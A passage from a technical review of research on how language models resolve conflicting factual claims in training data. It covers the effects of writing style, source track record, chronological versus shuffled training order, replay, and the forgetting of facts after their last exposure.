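| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5 |

The formal styles won by a small margin on average, but the margin varied widely between attributes. Newspaper style beat novel style in 80.1% of pairs about dates of birth but only 55.0% of pairs about employers. The plain test sentences might have favoured newspaper text because they were more similar to it, but when Li and colleagues rewrote them in the style of a novel, the newspaper versions still won 64.8% of the time.

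Newspaper style also beat social media style in three other models with about 7 billion parameters, including two trained mainly on Chinese. The scores ranged from 57.2 to 77.3. Within the Pythia family, the preference for newspaper style grew with model size.

Li and colleagues suspected that the models had learned during pretraining which styles tend to agree with other texts. To test this, they added people who each had one newspaper-style biography, one conflicting novel-style biography, and several neutral biographies that supported one or the other. The neutral biographies provided evidence about how reliable each style was. They then measured the models' preference between the two styles on a separate group of people, who had only one biography in each style.

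The preference for newspapers disappeared when equal numbers of neutral biographies supported each style, and it reversed when the neutral biographies supported the novels by nine to one. The model saw the competing claims about the test group equally often throughout, so it must have carried over what it learned from the biographies of other people. A model can therefore favor a claim because other claims in the same style had majority support.

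The experiment did not measure how many novel-style claims about a person would outweigh a single newspaper-style claim about them. Style clearly influenced which claim the model favored when contradictory claims were equally common, but the experiment gives no evidence that style could overcome a ten-to-one majority.

A later study suggests that style has a limited effect. Slocum and colleagues edited the documents they used to plant false facts, making them look more or less credible, and found that this had little effect on whether the model believed the facts. It mattered more that the documents were consistent with each other and stated the false fact directly, although replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests. This is not a replication, because the planted documents did not compete with an equal number of documents in another style. The two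 results would be consistent if style mattered mainly when the claims were otherwise evenly matched.

### When a source has a track record

A named source can also decide which of two otherwise evenly matched claims a model favours. *Formality is Favored* included a version in which each biography opened with the name of an invented newspaper. When one group of newspapers agreed more often with the neutral biographies, the model favoured that group's claims about other people too. It also learned to distinguish issues of a single newspaper by whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. With nine to one support, the preference kept growing until about the tenth epoch.

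*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar test on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The training data described 60 fictitious chatbots, and two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting accounts of what each one did. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included unsourced descriptions that matched one account or the other. The experimenters varied how often these descriptions matched TechNews, then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots.

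| How often TechNews matched the extra descriptions | How often the model gave TechNews's answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

A moderate difference in reliability was enough to decide nearly every case, which makes sense if the model always gives its most probable answer. If its answers had matched the outlets' record in proportion, TechNews would have won only about 75% of the time in the second row.

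In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a source's record changes how much a model learns from new text. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", alongside questions and answers about the aliases. A random string at the start of each definition marked its source. Definitions with one string always agreed with the answers (if "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "queen"), while definitions with the other string never did.

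In a second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which were right. It later answered questions about these people better when their definitions carried the reliable string. The difference was small but consistent across 20 seeds. The difference was just as strong when the experimenters trained the model on the data from both stages together, so it did not depend on the model first learning which string was reliable.

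In a further test, the string that usually marked true definitions marked false ones for 5% of its people, and the other string did the reverse. The model then absorbed some false definitions from the usually reliable source more than true ones from the usually unreliable source, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions. This is the clearest case here of a source's general record outweighing direct evidence about a particular fact. But each alias had only one definition, so the test doesn't show how many claims from an unreliable source would outweigh one from a reliable source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that repetition can reverse a preference for a credible source when the documents are in a prompt rather than in the training data.

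The effect first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. It weakened as the batch size grew and effectively disappeared when each update used the entire dataset. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not conclude that batch size was the direct cause, because large batches also made the model worse at the task in general. The effect also appeared only when the person's real name came at the end of the definition, which fits the earlier point that a cue can help a model predict an answer only if it comes before the answer.

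A business directory that is often wrong about other people could therefore have less influence on what a model learns about Ruth Amsel, even if its entry for her is correct. So a fair test of training order also has to attribute the competing claims to sources with equally accurate records.

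## Experiments that train on the same facts in date order or shuffled

Zhao and Zhu built a corpus from the records of invented people whose jobs and studies change over time. All the claims use the same templates and none names a source, so style and reputation can't favour one claim over another. They trained some models on each person's records from oldest to newest and others on the same records in random order.

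### People who change jobs

The smallest version uses synthetic biographies of 25,000 people, with six attributes per person and about fifty sentence templates per attribute. Each person has 1,000 records spread over the years 2000 to 2024, and each record gives all six attributes as they stood at the time. The date and city of birth never change. University and field of study typically change three times per person, and employer and employer's city ten times, at random points in the sequence of records.

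Zhao and Zhu made six corpora by combining two orders with three treatments of dates, in which all the records, a random half of them, or none open with their year ("In 2010, ..."). In the chronological corpora, each person's records run from oldest to newest, but the records of different people are mixed together. For each treatment of dates, the chronological and shuffled corpora contain the same text and differ only in order. The two undated corpora come closest to a plain contradiction, because they link one person with about eleven employers without indicating when each claim was true.

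The models had 110 million, 350 million or 682 million parameters, and the larger ones learned about more people. Each was trained from random weights for five passes through its corpus. The learning rate warmed up briefly, then fell to a tenth of its peak.

### What each model answers

For a dated query, the model's answer counted as correct if it named any value the person held that year. For an undated query, only the latest value counted as correct.

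When trained on dated records in chronological order, the 110-million-parameter model did well on questions about the years it had just trained on and badly on questions about other years. As an epoch moved from 2000 towards 2024, accuracy rose and then fell on questions about 2005, then 2010, 2015 and 2020 in turn. The cycle repeated when the next epoch started again from 2000. Zhao and Zhu call such a model a *specialist*. If they had stopped a run halfway through its last epoch, the model would probably have preferred employers from around 2012, although it had already seen the 2024 records four times.

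Shuffled training on the same dated records produced what the paper calls a *generalist*, a model that did well on every year. It did so before the first epoch ended, even on batches it had not yet trained on. Each person has about forty records per year, so a model can learn most values long before it has seen every record.

When the records are shuffled and undated, nothing in the training data favors the latest value. Zhao and Zhu plot the accuracy of the model trained this way without stating a figure, but they report that a similar 110-million-parameter model, trained on shuffled records of which half had dates, named the latest value on 25% of undated queries. A model that ignored order would score about the same. Because the changes fall at random points, each of a person's successive values appears in an equal share of the records on average. Such a model would therefore pick the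 latest of four universities about one time in four, and the latest of eleven employers about one time in eleven.

By the same symmetry, frequency cannot explain why chronological training favours the latest employer, which has only about 91 of a person's 1,000 records. In the toy model with r = 0.02, 91 claims at the end of a run are enough to raise the newest employer's probability from zero to 0.84. Zhao and Zhu did not train a model from newest to oldest, but reversing an undated corpus would produce another of the same statistical kind, so a model trained on it should favour the oldest employer.

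### Why date order makes the year almost useless

The specialist model trained in date order did badly on questions about 2005, even though every record in its corpus began with a year. The order of the records does not change the minimum loss over the whole corpus, but it changes how much the year helps reduce loss within a short stretch of training.

Let I stand for the person and attribute, Y for the year and V for the value. If a model ignores the year, the lowest loss it can reach on a stretch of records is the entropy H(V | I), which is the average uncertainty about the value, in bits, given the person and attribute. A model that uses the year can get down to H(V | I, Y). The difference is the conditional mutual information between year and value:

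H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y) = MI(V; Y | I)

Suppose a stretch of shuffled text contains ten records of Ruth Amsel, five from 2018 that name firm A and five from 2024 that name firm B. Without the year, the two firms are equally likely, so there is one bit of uncertainty about which firm a record names. The year removes that uncertainty. In a chronological stretch, ten records from 2015 to 2018 might all name firm A, which leaves no uncertainty for the year to remove.

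A stretch that contains a job change adds little. If a share ε of the records about a fact give something other than its most common value, and K different values occur, the year can save at most

h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1)

bits per record, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With two employers and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.08 bits. Zhao and Zhu found that a person's consecutive records agreed about 99% of the time in the dated chronological corpus and about 20% of the time after shuffling. In the stretches they measured, the year was worth at most 0.01 bits per record in chronological order and 0.69 bits in shuffled order.

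Gradient descent therefore does little to make the chronological model connect years with values. When Amsel changes jobs, the model can reduce its loss by replacing firm A with firm B, without keeping both.

To see how the year affected the answers, Zhao and Zhu took 115 dated questions whose historical answer differed from the 2024 answer. They ran each question with the historical year and then with 2024, copied one internal activation from the second run into the first, and measured how far the answer shifted. In the shuffled model, information about the year reached the answer position in the first attention block. In the chronological model, the year influenced the answer less, and its effect built up slowly over many layers. The chronological model processes the date but has not learned to rely on it, so a date in the text does not by itself keep a newer claim from overriding an older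 one.

### How many updates it takes to replace a claim

Zhao and Zhu then measured how quickly each model accepted a new value. In one example, the model had learned that a man worked at Google in 2020, and the update stated that he worked at PepsiCo. They trained the models on the updates with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. An update succeeded when the new value became more probable than its strongest rival from before the update.

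Chronological models needed 27% to 58% fewer steps than shuffled ones to replace a known value, depending on model size and how dates were treated. For facts about people absent from pretraining, they needed 29% to 54% fewer steps. In the undated corpora, the number of steps needed to replace a value rose from 88 in the smallest shuffled model to 118 in the largest, but stayed near 50 in the chronological models.

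They explain the number of steps, N, with this formula:

N = D / (ηA‖g‖₁)

- D is the gap to close, which is the log-probability of the rival minus that of the new value. If the rival starts at 0.9 and the new value at 0.001, D is about 6.8.
- η is the learning rate.
- ‖g‖₁ measures how strongly the new value's loss responds to the added weights at the start. It is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient.
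- A is a constant of about 1.3 that converts the speed of the first step into an average speed. Zhao and Zhu fitted it once, on half of the updates to the undated chronological models.

The denominator is a speed because the optimiser, Adam, moves every weight by about η on its first step, whatever the size of that weight's gradient, in the direction that reduces the loss. The log-probability of the new value therefore rises by about η times the sum of the absolute gradients. The rival starts with nearly all the probability that the two share, so its log-probability hardly changes at first, and the gap closes about as fast as the new value's log-probability rises.

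For the undated corpora at 110 million parameters, the chronological model started with a gap 1.27 times as large as the shuffled model's and a gradient 2.82 times as large. The formula therefore predicts that it needs 1.27/2.82, or about 0.45, times as many steps as the shuffled model. It took 51 steps and the shuffled model took 88, a ratio of 0.58. Most of the difference between the predicted and observed ratios comes from A, which the formula treats as the same for every model. The average speed was 1.3 times the initial speed in the chronological model and 1.8 times in the shuffled one, whose gradient kept growing during the update. Correcting for this changes the prediction to about 0.62. Across all the models, predicted and observed steps had a correlation of 0.91.

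The chronological model preferred its old value by a wider margin but lost that preference sooner. The strength of a model's preference for a claim is therefore a poor guide to how much contrary training would reverse it.

Chronological models kept their advantage when Zhao and Zhu changed the random initialisation, the optimiser and the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, where a larger gradient also means a larger step, the saving on facts that change over time reached 89%. Savings were still 20% to 52% when a new belief had to meet a stricter standard than overtaking one rival, such as a probability of at least 0.5. But all these tests used the prompt that the model had just been updated on, so they do not show whether it would name the new employer when asked in other words or use that fact in further reasoning.

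### A shuffled history and an ordered present

Zhao and Zhu combined shuffling with date order to train a model that can answer questions about the past but gives current answers by default. They shuffled all records from before 2021 and kept their dates. For later records, they removed half of the dates and kept each person's records in date order. Of all their training orders, only this one gave high accuracy on both dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present. Compared with shuffling everything, it also cut the steps needed for an update by 16% to 44%, and the updates changed fewer answers about other people.

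They repeated the test with invented software tools, using version numbers in place of years. They also used the mixed design for continued pretraining. For the biographies, they started from the shuffled model that had scored 25% on undated queries and gave it one more pass over records it had already seen. The table shows how often each model gave the latest value when the question named no year or version.

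| Test | Recent records in order | Same records shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, continued pretraining | 93% | 22% |
| Software tools, trained from scratch | 98% | 26% |
| Software tools, continued pretraining | 99% | 76% |

The first row is the study's clearest evidence for a recency effect. Both runs started from the same model, repeated the same records and kept the learning rate constant, so only order can account for the 71-point difference. The ordered run also answered 98% of dated questions correctly, because it included shuffled, dated records from each person's past. In the last row, shuffling lowered the score by less.

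Zhao and Zhu also trained Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, further on 5,324 real facts that changed between 2001 and 2023. One was the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur, who was Mauricio Pochettino until 2019, José Mourinho in 2020 and Antonio Conte from 2021. The training text included questions about recent years, in chronological order and without dates, and questions about the whole period, in random order and with dates. Ordinary web text made up more than a third of the tokens.

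Training in date order raised accuracy on undated questions about the latest answer from 42% to 98%, and accuracy on past years from 40% to 99%. Order explains only part of this gain, because the model also trained on the answers themselves. Comparing it with a model trained on shuffled facts is fairer, and the shuffled model needed about 1.8 times as many steps to learn a new answer. Replaying the history preserved past answers only for the facts it contained. On similar facts left out of the replay, the ordered and shuffled models both lost about a quarter of the past answers that the original model had given correctly.

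The models trained from scratch saw each person about 5,000 times over five epochs, always in sentences from the same templates. A web corpus might mention Ruth Amsel 44 times, each in a different context and with much more unrelated text in between, and none of these experiments tested that. The values were also all true at some point, although in an undated corpus like this one, a misprinted employer would look the same as a former one.

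### Reversing the order of two contradictory sources

Few published experiments present two contradictory claims equally often and then reverse their order. The closest, *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (Chen, 2026), concerns two rules for writing answers. Chen fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics problems from two sources. Source A had 864 problems with their normal answers, and source B had 864 other problems with every answer increased by one. Chen then tested the model on 200 new problems and calculated the share of answers that followed B's rule, counting only answers that fitted one of the two rules.

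When A came first, B's share was 0.87. When B came first, it was 0.03, or at most about 0.09 after allowing for a small inconsistency in the scoring. Shuffled training gave 0.41, somewhat below half, probably because the model was already more likely to give normal answers. The total number of answers that fitted either rule hardly changed. In both orders, the model's answers mostly followed the later source, as the toy model predicts.

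The switch was also fast. In the run that ended on B, B's share rose from 0.03 to 0.72 within the first 54 updates on B. Most of that rise came between updates 12 and 32, when the model had seen roughly 200 to 500 examples of B.

In a second corpus, both sources were correct, but source A wrote its answers as numerals and source B spelled them out. With twice as many examples of A as of B, shuffled training gave B a share of 0.31, close to its one third of the data. When all the B examples came last, B's share was 0.70, even though it still had half as many examples as A.

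Chen also tested the learning rate, using the first corpus. Some runs alternated between blocks of A and blocks of B, always ending on B. Each block lasted 27 or 54 updates, with 54 updates enough for one pass through one source.

| Order | B's share, rate falling to zero | B's share, constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 0.413 | 0.363 |
| Alternating blocks of 27 updates | 0.407 | 0.565 |
| Alternating blocks of 54 updates | 0.492 | 0.816 |
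| All of A, then all of B | 0.869 | 0.850 |

At a constant learning rate, longer blocks gave the final source a larger advantage. The falling rate removed most of that advantage in the alternating runs, which supports the prediction that a lower rate late in training weakens recency. The last row appears to be an exception because Chen restarted the learning rate before B in that run, so B began at the full rate even under the falling schedule. That run therefore does not test whether a low enough rate would let the earlier claim win. Chen tried to remove the restart, but the replacement run learned less overall, so a fair comparison was not possible.

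An effect this large seems to require contradiction. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared blocked with shuffled training on two corpora whose halves followed conflicting rules. Blocking instead of shuffling changed the share by 0.27 on one corpus and 0.44 on the other, but by only 0.005 when both halves followed the same rule. The paper also tested both orders for pairs of mathematical skills that did not conflict. The largest difference in accuracy was 6.2 percentage points, but repeating the runs gave 1.0 and then −1.5.

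Order can still matter when the training texts don't contradict each other. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) describes 99 runs that compared training on two blocks of examples, in each order, with training on the same examples shuffled. It reports that, for one pair of sources, putting a particular source last raised accuracy on a target task by 7.75 points over shuffling. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney (2026) worked at a much smaller scale, training models for one small step on each of two kinds of text, such as news and law, in both orders. Sweeney could tell from the two resulting models' weights which order had produced which in 92% of cases, though this trace of the order faded with further training.

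In a final test, Chen added a marker to each prompt in the corpus of numerals and words to indicate which form to use. Under one of the rules, the marker reduced the accuracy gap between blocked and shuffled training from 9.9 percentage points to 0.06. But every prompt within a block has the same marker, so the marker gives the model as little information there as the year does in a chronological stretch of biographies.

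The outcome probably differed because Qwen already understood the marker. After training only on spelled-out answers, it still gave correct numerals for 38% of problems when the marker called for them. Zhao and Zhu's chronological models started from random weights, and using a year had rarely helped them in training. A model that has already learned what dates mean might therefore retain both of Ruth Amsel's employers after training on many newer pages, if the pages and the question both give the year.

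## Pretraining on web text in date order

Fabre and colleagues, working with the French AI laboratory Kyutai, tested date order on ordinary web pages, where some claims are far more common than others and each is worded in many ways. They trained two language models with 6 billion parameters on about 2.5 trillion tokens each. One model received its pages year by year, in the order they were collected, and the other received them in random order. The study appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference.

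### Two runs and their checkpoints

Both runs used Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly releases new snapshots of the web. The ordered run used five snapshots from each year between 2018 and 2025, about 315 billion tokens per year, starting with the oldest. The shuffled run mixed snapshots from 2020 to 2024. The two models had the same architecture and training settings.

After the ordered model had trained on each year's text, the experimenters copied it and gave the copy a cooldown, training it on that year's text for 30,000 updates while lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001. They tested this copy, while the main run continued at the full rate. This gave eight models, one for each year from 2018 to 2025. They copied the shuffled model at the same token counts to compare models that had trained on equal amounts of text.

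These settings strongly favour recent text. In the formula that Bergsma and colleagues use for AdamW, an update's contribution to the model shrinks with each later update by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay, which here is 0.001 × 0.025 = 0.000025. One year of text takes about 75,000 updates, so at the peak learning rate about 15% of an update's contribution remains after one year and 2% after two. If knowledge faded this fast, the ordered model would retain facts from 2018 only where later pages repeated them.

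### A test built from facts that change

The experimenters built a test called KairosQA from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts. Each item pairs a subject with a relation, such as a football club and "head coach". They kept only pairs whose answer changed at least twice between 2018 and 2025 and whose subject was in the top fifth by Wikipedia page views. That left 7,167 pairs, of which 6,315 had a valid answer for 2024. Three quarters of the 2024 questions were about sports teams, awards or head coaches, and only around 1% were about employers.

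Every question names a year. In the multiple-choice version, the model's answer is the option with the highest log-probability per character. The wrong options come from neighbouring years where possible. For example, one question asks for the 2024 insect of the year, the minotaur beetle, and the wrong options include the winners from 2022, 2023 and 2025. A model that has learned only that these insects all won the title can only guess which one is right. In a second version, the model writes its own answer, and an F1 score between 0 and 1 measures how well its words match the correct answer.

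### Which years each model knew best

Each ordered checkpoint did best on the year just before its data ended, so the peak moved forward as training continued. The shuffled model had peaks at 2015 and 2020, and its accuracy fell almost to chance for 2024, although its corpus included pages collected that year. Training the shuffled model longer hardly changed this pattern.

The table shows the final ordered model's accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25%. The last column is for a model that averages the weights of all eight ordered checkpoints, which was one attempt to recover older knowledge.

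| Year in the question | Final ordered model | Average of eight checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34.1% | 29.7% |
| 2019 | 33.2% | 29.0% |
| 2020 | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| 2021 | 33.8% | 25.3% |
| 2022 | 35.2% | 25.2% |
| 2023 | 38.2% | 24.4% |
| 2024 | 38.6% | 24.6% |
| 2025 | 38.3% | 23.7% |

The final model was weakest on 2020, about six points below its best year. Averaging lowered its scores for every year. Fabre and colleagues also tried replay in a final cooldown, with half the text from unseen 2025 pages and half from 2020 pages selected for educational content. This slightly improved multiple-choice accuracy on older facts but did not improve the written answers, and it lowered accuracy on 2021 to 2025. Changing the proportions improved results for one period only by worsening them for the other.

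Date order did not reduce general ability by the end of training. On OLMES, a collection of language and knowledge tests, the shuffled model led for the first half of the run, but the ordered model caught up in the final third. The delay may have come partly from weaker text in the early snapshots. The 2021 checkpoint scored 73.2% on OLMES after a learning-rate cooldown on 2024 pages, compared with 71.7% after a cooldown on 2021 pages.

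Fabre and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Olmo 3 7B and three sizes of Qwen3. All of them did worse on more recent questions, and several were close to chance for 2024. Larger models of the same family scored higher overall but showed the same decline. On questions from 2023 onwards, the ordered model beat even the larger models. This comparison is less informative than comparing Kyutai's own two models, because the developers used different data and training methods. Llama's data also ended in December 2023, so it could not have included an appointment made in 2024. Still, the decline fits other evidence that models' knowledge lags behind their cutoffs. For example, van Adrichem and colleagues found that a perplexity test dated OLMo 2 7B to 2018, although its data ran to December 2023.

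### A small advantage spread over many facts

With two options, the final ordered model answered only about 58% of the 2024 questions correctly. The wrong option was usually a true answer for the same subject in another year, so the model often chose an employer, coach or winner from the wrong year. With twelve options, it scored about 22%, against 7.7% for guessing.

If the model can answer some questions reliably and guesses at the rest, its scores with two, four and twelve options all imply that it can answer between 15% and 18% of the questions. Real knowledge is not all-or-nothing, but the three estimates agree well enough to give an idea of the scale.

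The model's written answers about 2024 had an F1 score of about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of the subjects, but only 0.10 to 0.15 for the less popular half. Even that half was well known, since the test had already excluded the least popular four fifths of subjects. The model would probably score lower on a person with 44 web pages, like Ruth Amsel.

Date order had a far stronger effect on Zhao and Zhu's invented biographies than on the facts in the Kyutai study. The Kyutai study suggests that a much larger model trained on ordinary web pages still tends to favor more recent claims, but the tendency is modest and was measured across thousands of facts. It does not show that a model will always believe the later of two claims.

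The evidence also depends heavily on one test. On TAQA, an older set of questions about changing facts, all the models scored too low for the experimenters to draw strong conclusions from the differences. They describe only one full run in each order, so the study gives no estimate of how much the results would vary between runs.

### What differed besides order

The two corpora covered different years because Kyutai had trained the shuffled model before this project began. The final ordered model therefore had an extra year of pages from which to learn about 2024. A fairer comparison uses the ordered checkpoint whose data ended in 2024. That checkpoint did best on 2023, where the shuffled model's performance was already declining. The ordered run's extra pages from 2018 and 2019 cannot easily explain this, since they should have strengthened older claims.

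Crawl dates are also only a rough guide to the age of a claim. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a corpus taken from a single crawl in April 2019. It dated a million sampled pages by when the Internet Archive first recorded each address, and estimated that 92% were from 2011 to 2019. A noticeable share of the rest were between ten and twenty years old when crawled. These estimates are rough because the archive sometimes records a page many months after its creation. Sorting pages by when they were written, rather than by when they were crawled, might therefore produce a stronger recency effect than Kyutai found.

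Every question in KairosQA names a year, so the benchmark doesn't test undated queries. Zhao and Zhu's chronological models made little use of dates, and a model that ignored them and always favoured the newest value would do well on recent questions and badly on old ones. This can't fully explain the results here, because the final ordered model scored 34% on questions about 2018 even though the options often included newer values. It may have partly used the year, or the older values may have remained stronger for some subjects. Undated questions would help show which value the model favours by default. Kyutai's *Kairos* release includes the questions and the ordered model, so other researchers could run this test.

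### Repetition or order?

According to the study's abstract, shuffled training peaks on older data ["possibly due to increased factual repetition"]. The conclusion makes the stronger claim that shuffling is a primary driver of the lag. This goes beyond the evidence, because frequency alone could produce the shuffled model's result.

That frequency comes partly from repeated crawling of old pages. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023, although the corpus also included a Wikipedia dump from 2023.

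They also compared two sets of Pythia models, which comes close to an experiment on repetition. One set was trained on the Pile, which includes three copies of a March 2020 Wikipedia dump, and best predicted articles as they stood that month. The other set, trained on a deduplicated Pile, showed no sharp peak in performance around that month and best predicted somewhat older versions, probably because the remaining copies came from older web pages. So changing the number of copies can change which period a model's knowledge reflects, even if the date order stays the same. However, the test measured how well the models predicted whole articles, not which of two claims they preferred.

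New claims would be at a disadvantage even if nobody copied old pages. A coach appointed in 2024 cannot appear as the current coach in snapshots from 2020 to 2023. If each year supplied a fifth of the shuffled corpus, the new name could appear in at most a fifth of it, while the predecessor's name could appear throughout. Shuffling can produce the lag without favouring old claims, because it does nothing to offset their greater number, whereas date order puts the pages with the new name at the end.

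The cleanest way to separate the two explanations would be to train three models on the same snapshots, one with the oldest first, one with the newest first and one with them shuffled. Every claim would appear the same number of times in each run. If only repetition mattered, all three models would do best on the same years, but if order mattered, the model trained newest first should do best on the earliest years. Researchers could also count the pages that support each value and compare models on facts whose old and new values are equally common.

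Removing pages that appeared in an earlier crawl would be less reliable. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) chose not to do this by default in *TiC-LM*, because a filter might discard an updated page in which only a few key facts had changed. That could remove the claim that a test of recency needs.

### Training month by month

TiC-LM, a benchmark for updating models over time, uses 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl from May 2013 to July 2024. Li and colleagues trained models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters at length on the earliest month, then continued pretraining on each later month in turn. They measured how well each monthly model predicted unseen pages from each of the other months. They compared these models with one trained from scratch on all the months together.

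The table shows selected results for 3-billion-parameter models trained on 440 billion tokens. Each number is a model's average log-perplexity minus the reference model's. Log-perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. A difference of 0.082 means perplexity was about 8.5% higher.

| Training method | Current month | Earlier months |
|---|---|---|
| New text only | −0.011 | 0.082 |
| New text only, with peak learning rate falling over the months | −0.002 | 0.058 |
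| Half new text, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Half replay, with falling peak rate | 0.016 | −0.002 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 0.044 | 0.001 |

The replay text came in equal amounts from the earlier months of the same web corpus. Using it for half of each update nearly eliminated the extra error on old pages but slightly increased error on new ones. Giving every month an equal share worked less well, because the current month's share shrank as the history grew. Half replay with a falling peak learning rate roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less compute.

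The learning rate affected the results as the toy model predicts. Within each month, the rate rose to a peak and then fell. The best fixed peak for the monthly updates was 0.0001, one thirtieth of the rate in the initial training. With lower peaks, the model retained more of the old text but did worse on the current month. Higher peaks made every result worse, including those on the current month.

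Whether replay helped also depended on how quickly the subject changed. Replay improved predictions of mathematics answers and of documentation for NumPy, a long-established programming library. It made predictions worse for Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, and for PyTorch, a library released in 2016. With replay, much of the training text came from pages collected before PyTorch existed.

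The results for facts were less clear than the losses on whole pages suggest. Li and colleagues tested how well models predicted proper nouns in Wikipedia passages that had changed between two dumps, and in passages that had not. Even without replay, models often did best on a given month's passages after training on crawls from several years later. They apparently kept learning the same facts from later crawls, perhaps because Common Crawl was slow to collect the relevant Wikipedia pages. A model trained in crawl order may therefore still be seeing an old claim long after it first appeared.

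TiC-LM uses only perplexity-based measures for the material that changes over time, because accuracy tests were too noisy for models of this size. It does not test which of two conflicting answers a model would give. It shows that training on web text in date order causes forgetting and that replay can limit it. The harder problem in the Kyutai study was keeping both an old answer and a new one, each matched to the right year.

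### Web text changes along with the facts

Training on a corpus in date order also changes the kind of text a model sees as training proceeds. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, examined three web corpora with records starting in 2013. Over time, the documents grew longer and easier to compress, and their mix of topics and parts of speech moved steadily away from that of the first year. Some of the change came from Common Crawl widening its coverage in 2017, when the number of different sites in the corpora doubled or tripled.

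To see whether this affects learning, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each corpus. The models predicted text from nearby years best, and they predicted later years less well than earlier ones. Each model was trained on only one year, so the order of years in training cannot explain this pattern.

Kyutai's ordered model therefore finished training on text that was closer to the present in topic and style as well as in facts, which could have helped it on recent questions. But style is unlikely to explain all of the result, because KairosQA uses short questions with the same kinds of wording for every year.

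Developers can also favour newer claims by leaving out old pages, without ordering the rest. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on the latest five years of text with models trained on everything up to the same date. The models trained on recent text were usually better at predicting the next year's general web pages and medical papers, but had no clear advantage on scientific preprints. Discarding old text works by changing how often a model sees each claim, and its value depends on how fast the field changes.

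### Keeping the periods apart

One way to keep later training from overwriting older claims is to store each period in separate parameters. *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trained six models of 480 million parameters, called experts, on separate two-year slices of the web from 2013 to 2024. Adding a new expert does not alter the old ones. For a question about a given year, the system switches off the experts trained on later periods and combines the probabilities from the others.

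The best versions of TiMoE scored about 3% above released models with around 3 billion parameters on 10,063 questions whose wrong options were past, future or irrelevant answers. They also chose fewer outdated answers. The comparison was not quite equal, because TiMoE received the year as a separate setting while the other models had to read it in the question. TiMoE was weaker in general ability, with its best version averaging 49.6% on eight standard tests, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text.

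In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve separate models from scratch, with data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, to stop financial forecasts from drawing on events that had not yet happened. Each model's perplexity on company news headlines began to rise around its cutoff. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier series with the same purpose, in which each year's model started from the previous year's and continued training on new text. Comparing the two designs on facts that changed over time, with matched data and model sizes, could show how much text from an earlier period still influences a model's answers after later training.

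An older approach trains a single model on text labeled with its date. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) proposed this as a small change to pretraining and introduced TempLAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts that change. Faro and colleagues also describe TempoBERT, a 2022 system by Rosin and colleagues, which was trained to predict the hidden date from the text.

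Labels for place and source have shown some benefit on news text. *MAPLE* (2026) found that including them during pretraining brought a modest but consistent gain over supplying them only with the question. Most of the benefit probably came from web addresses, which often identify the country and the outlet. The paper suggests adding publication dates but does not test them. For general web pages, a developer would first need to find those dates, because a label based on the crawl date would mark Ruth Amsel's 2016 page as new whenever a crawler collected it again.

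## How long a claim survives after its last exposure

A model can come to believe a later claim because training on it overwrites an earlier one, or because the model has already forgotten the earlier one. Training in date order mixes these two processes, since the model sees a lot of unrelated text between an old claim and its replacement. To measure forgetting alone, researchers insert a claim at a known point in training and track how well the model retains it while training on other text.

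### Invented facts in a real pretraining run

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied this with OLMo, an open model whose developers published its checkpoints and the order of its training data. GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars led by a prime minister named Zorgon. The researchers resumed pretraining from saved checkpoints and added these passages to the ordinary batches. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times word for word, and forty appeared ten times in a new paraphrase each time. The repeats were 100 updates apart. The models then trained on ordinary text alone for about 1,500 more updates.

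Each passage came with fifteen unfinished sentences, and the score was the log-probability the model gave to the correct ending. Five sentences came straight from the passage, five reworded it, and five required the model to combine several statements from the passage.

The score jumped after every exposure, peaked some updates later, and then fell. The peak was delayed because the optimiser spreads the effect of each batch over several steps. Copied sentences gained the most, and sentences that combined statements gained the least. The gains accumulated over ten exposures because each exposure arrived before the previous gain had disappeared.

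### Reading the forgetting curve

Chang and colleagues measured the share of the gain that remained t updates after the final peak:

R(t) = (score at t − score before the first exposure) / (score at the peak − score before the first exposure)

R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model has lost the whole gain. Plotted against the logarithm of t, R fell in a nearly straight line. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a straight line on that plot is strictly a logarithmic decay. For the 7-billion-parameter model at its 500-billion-token checkpoint, with paraphrased passages and reworded test sentences, the slope was 0.23. Base-10 logarithms fit their other estimates, which gives

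R(t) ≈ 1 − 0.23 log₁₀ t

| Updates since the peak | Share of the gain left |
|---|---|
| 10 | 77% |
| 100 | 54% |
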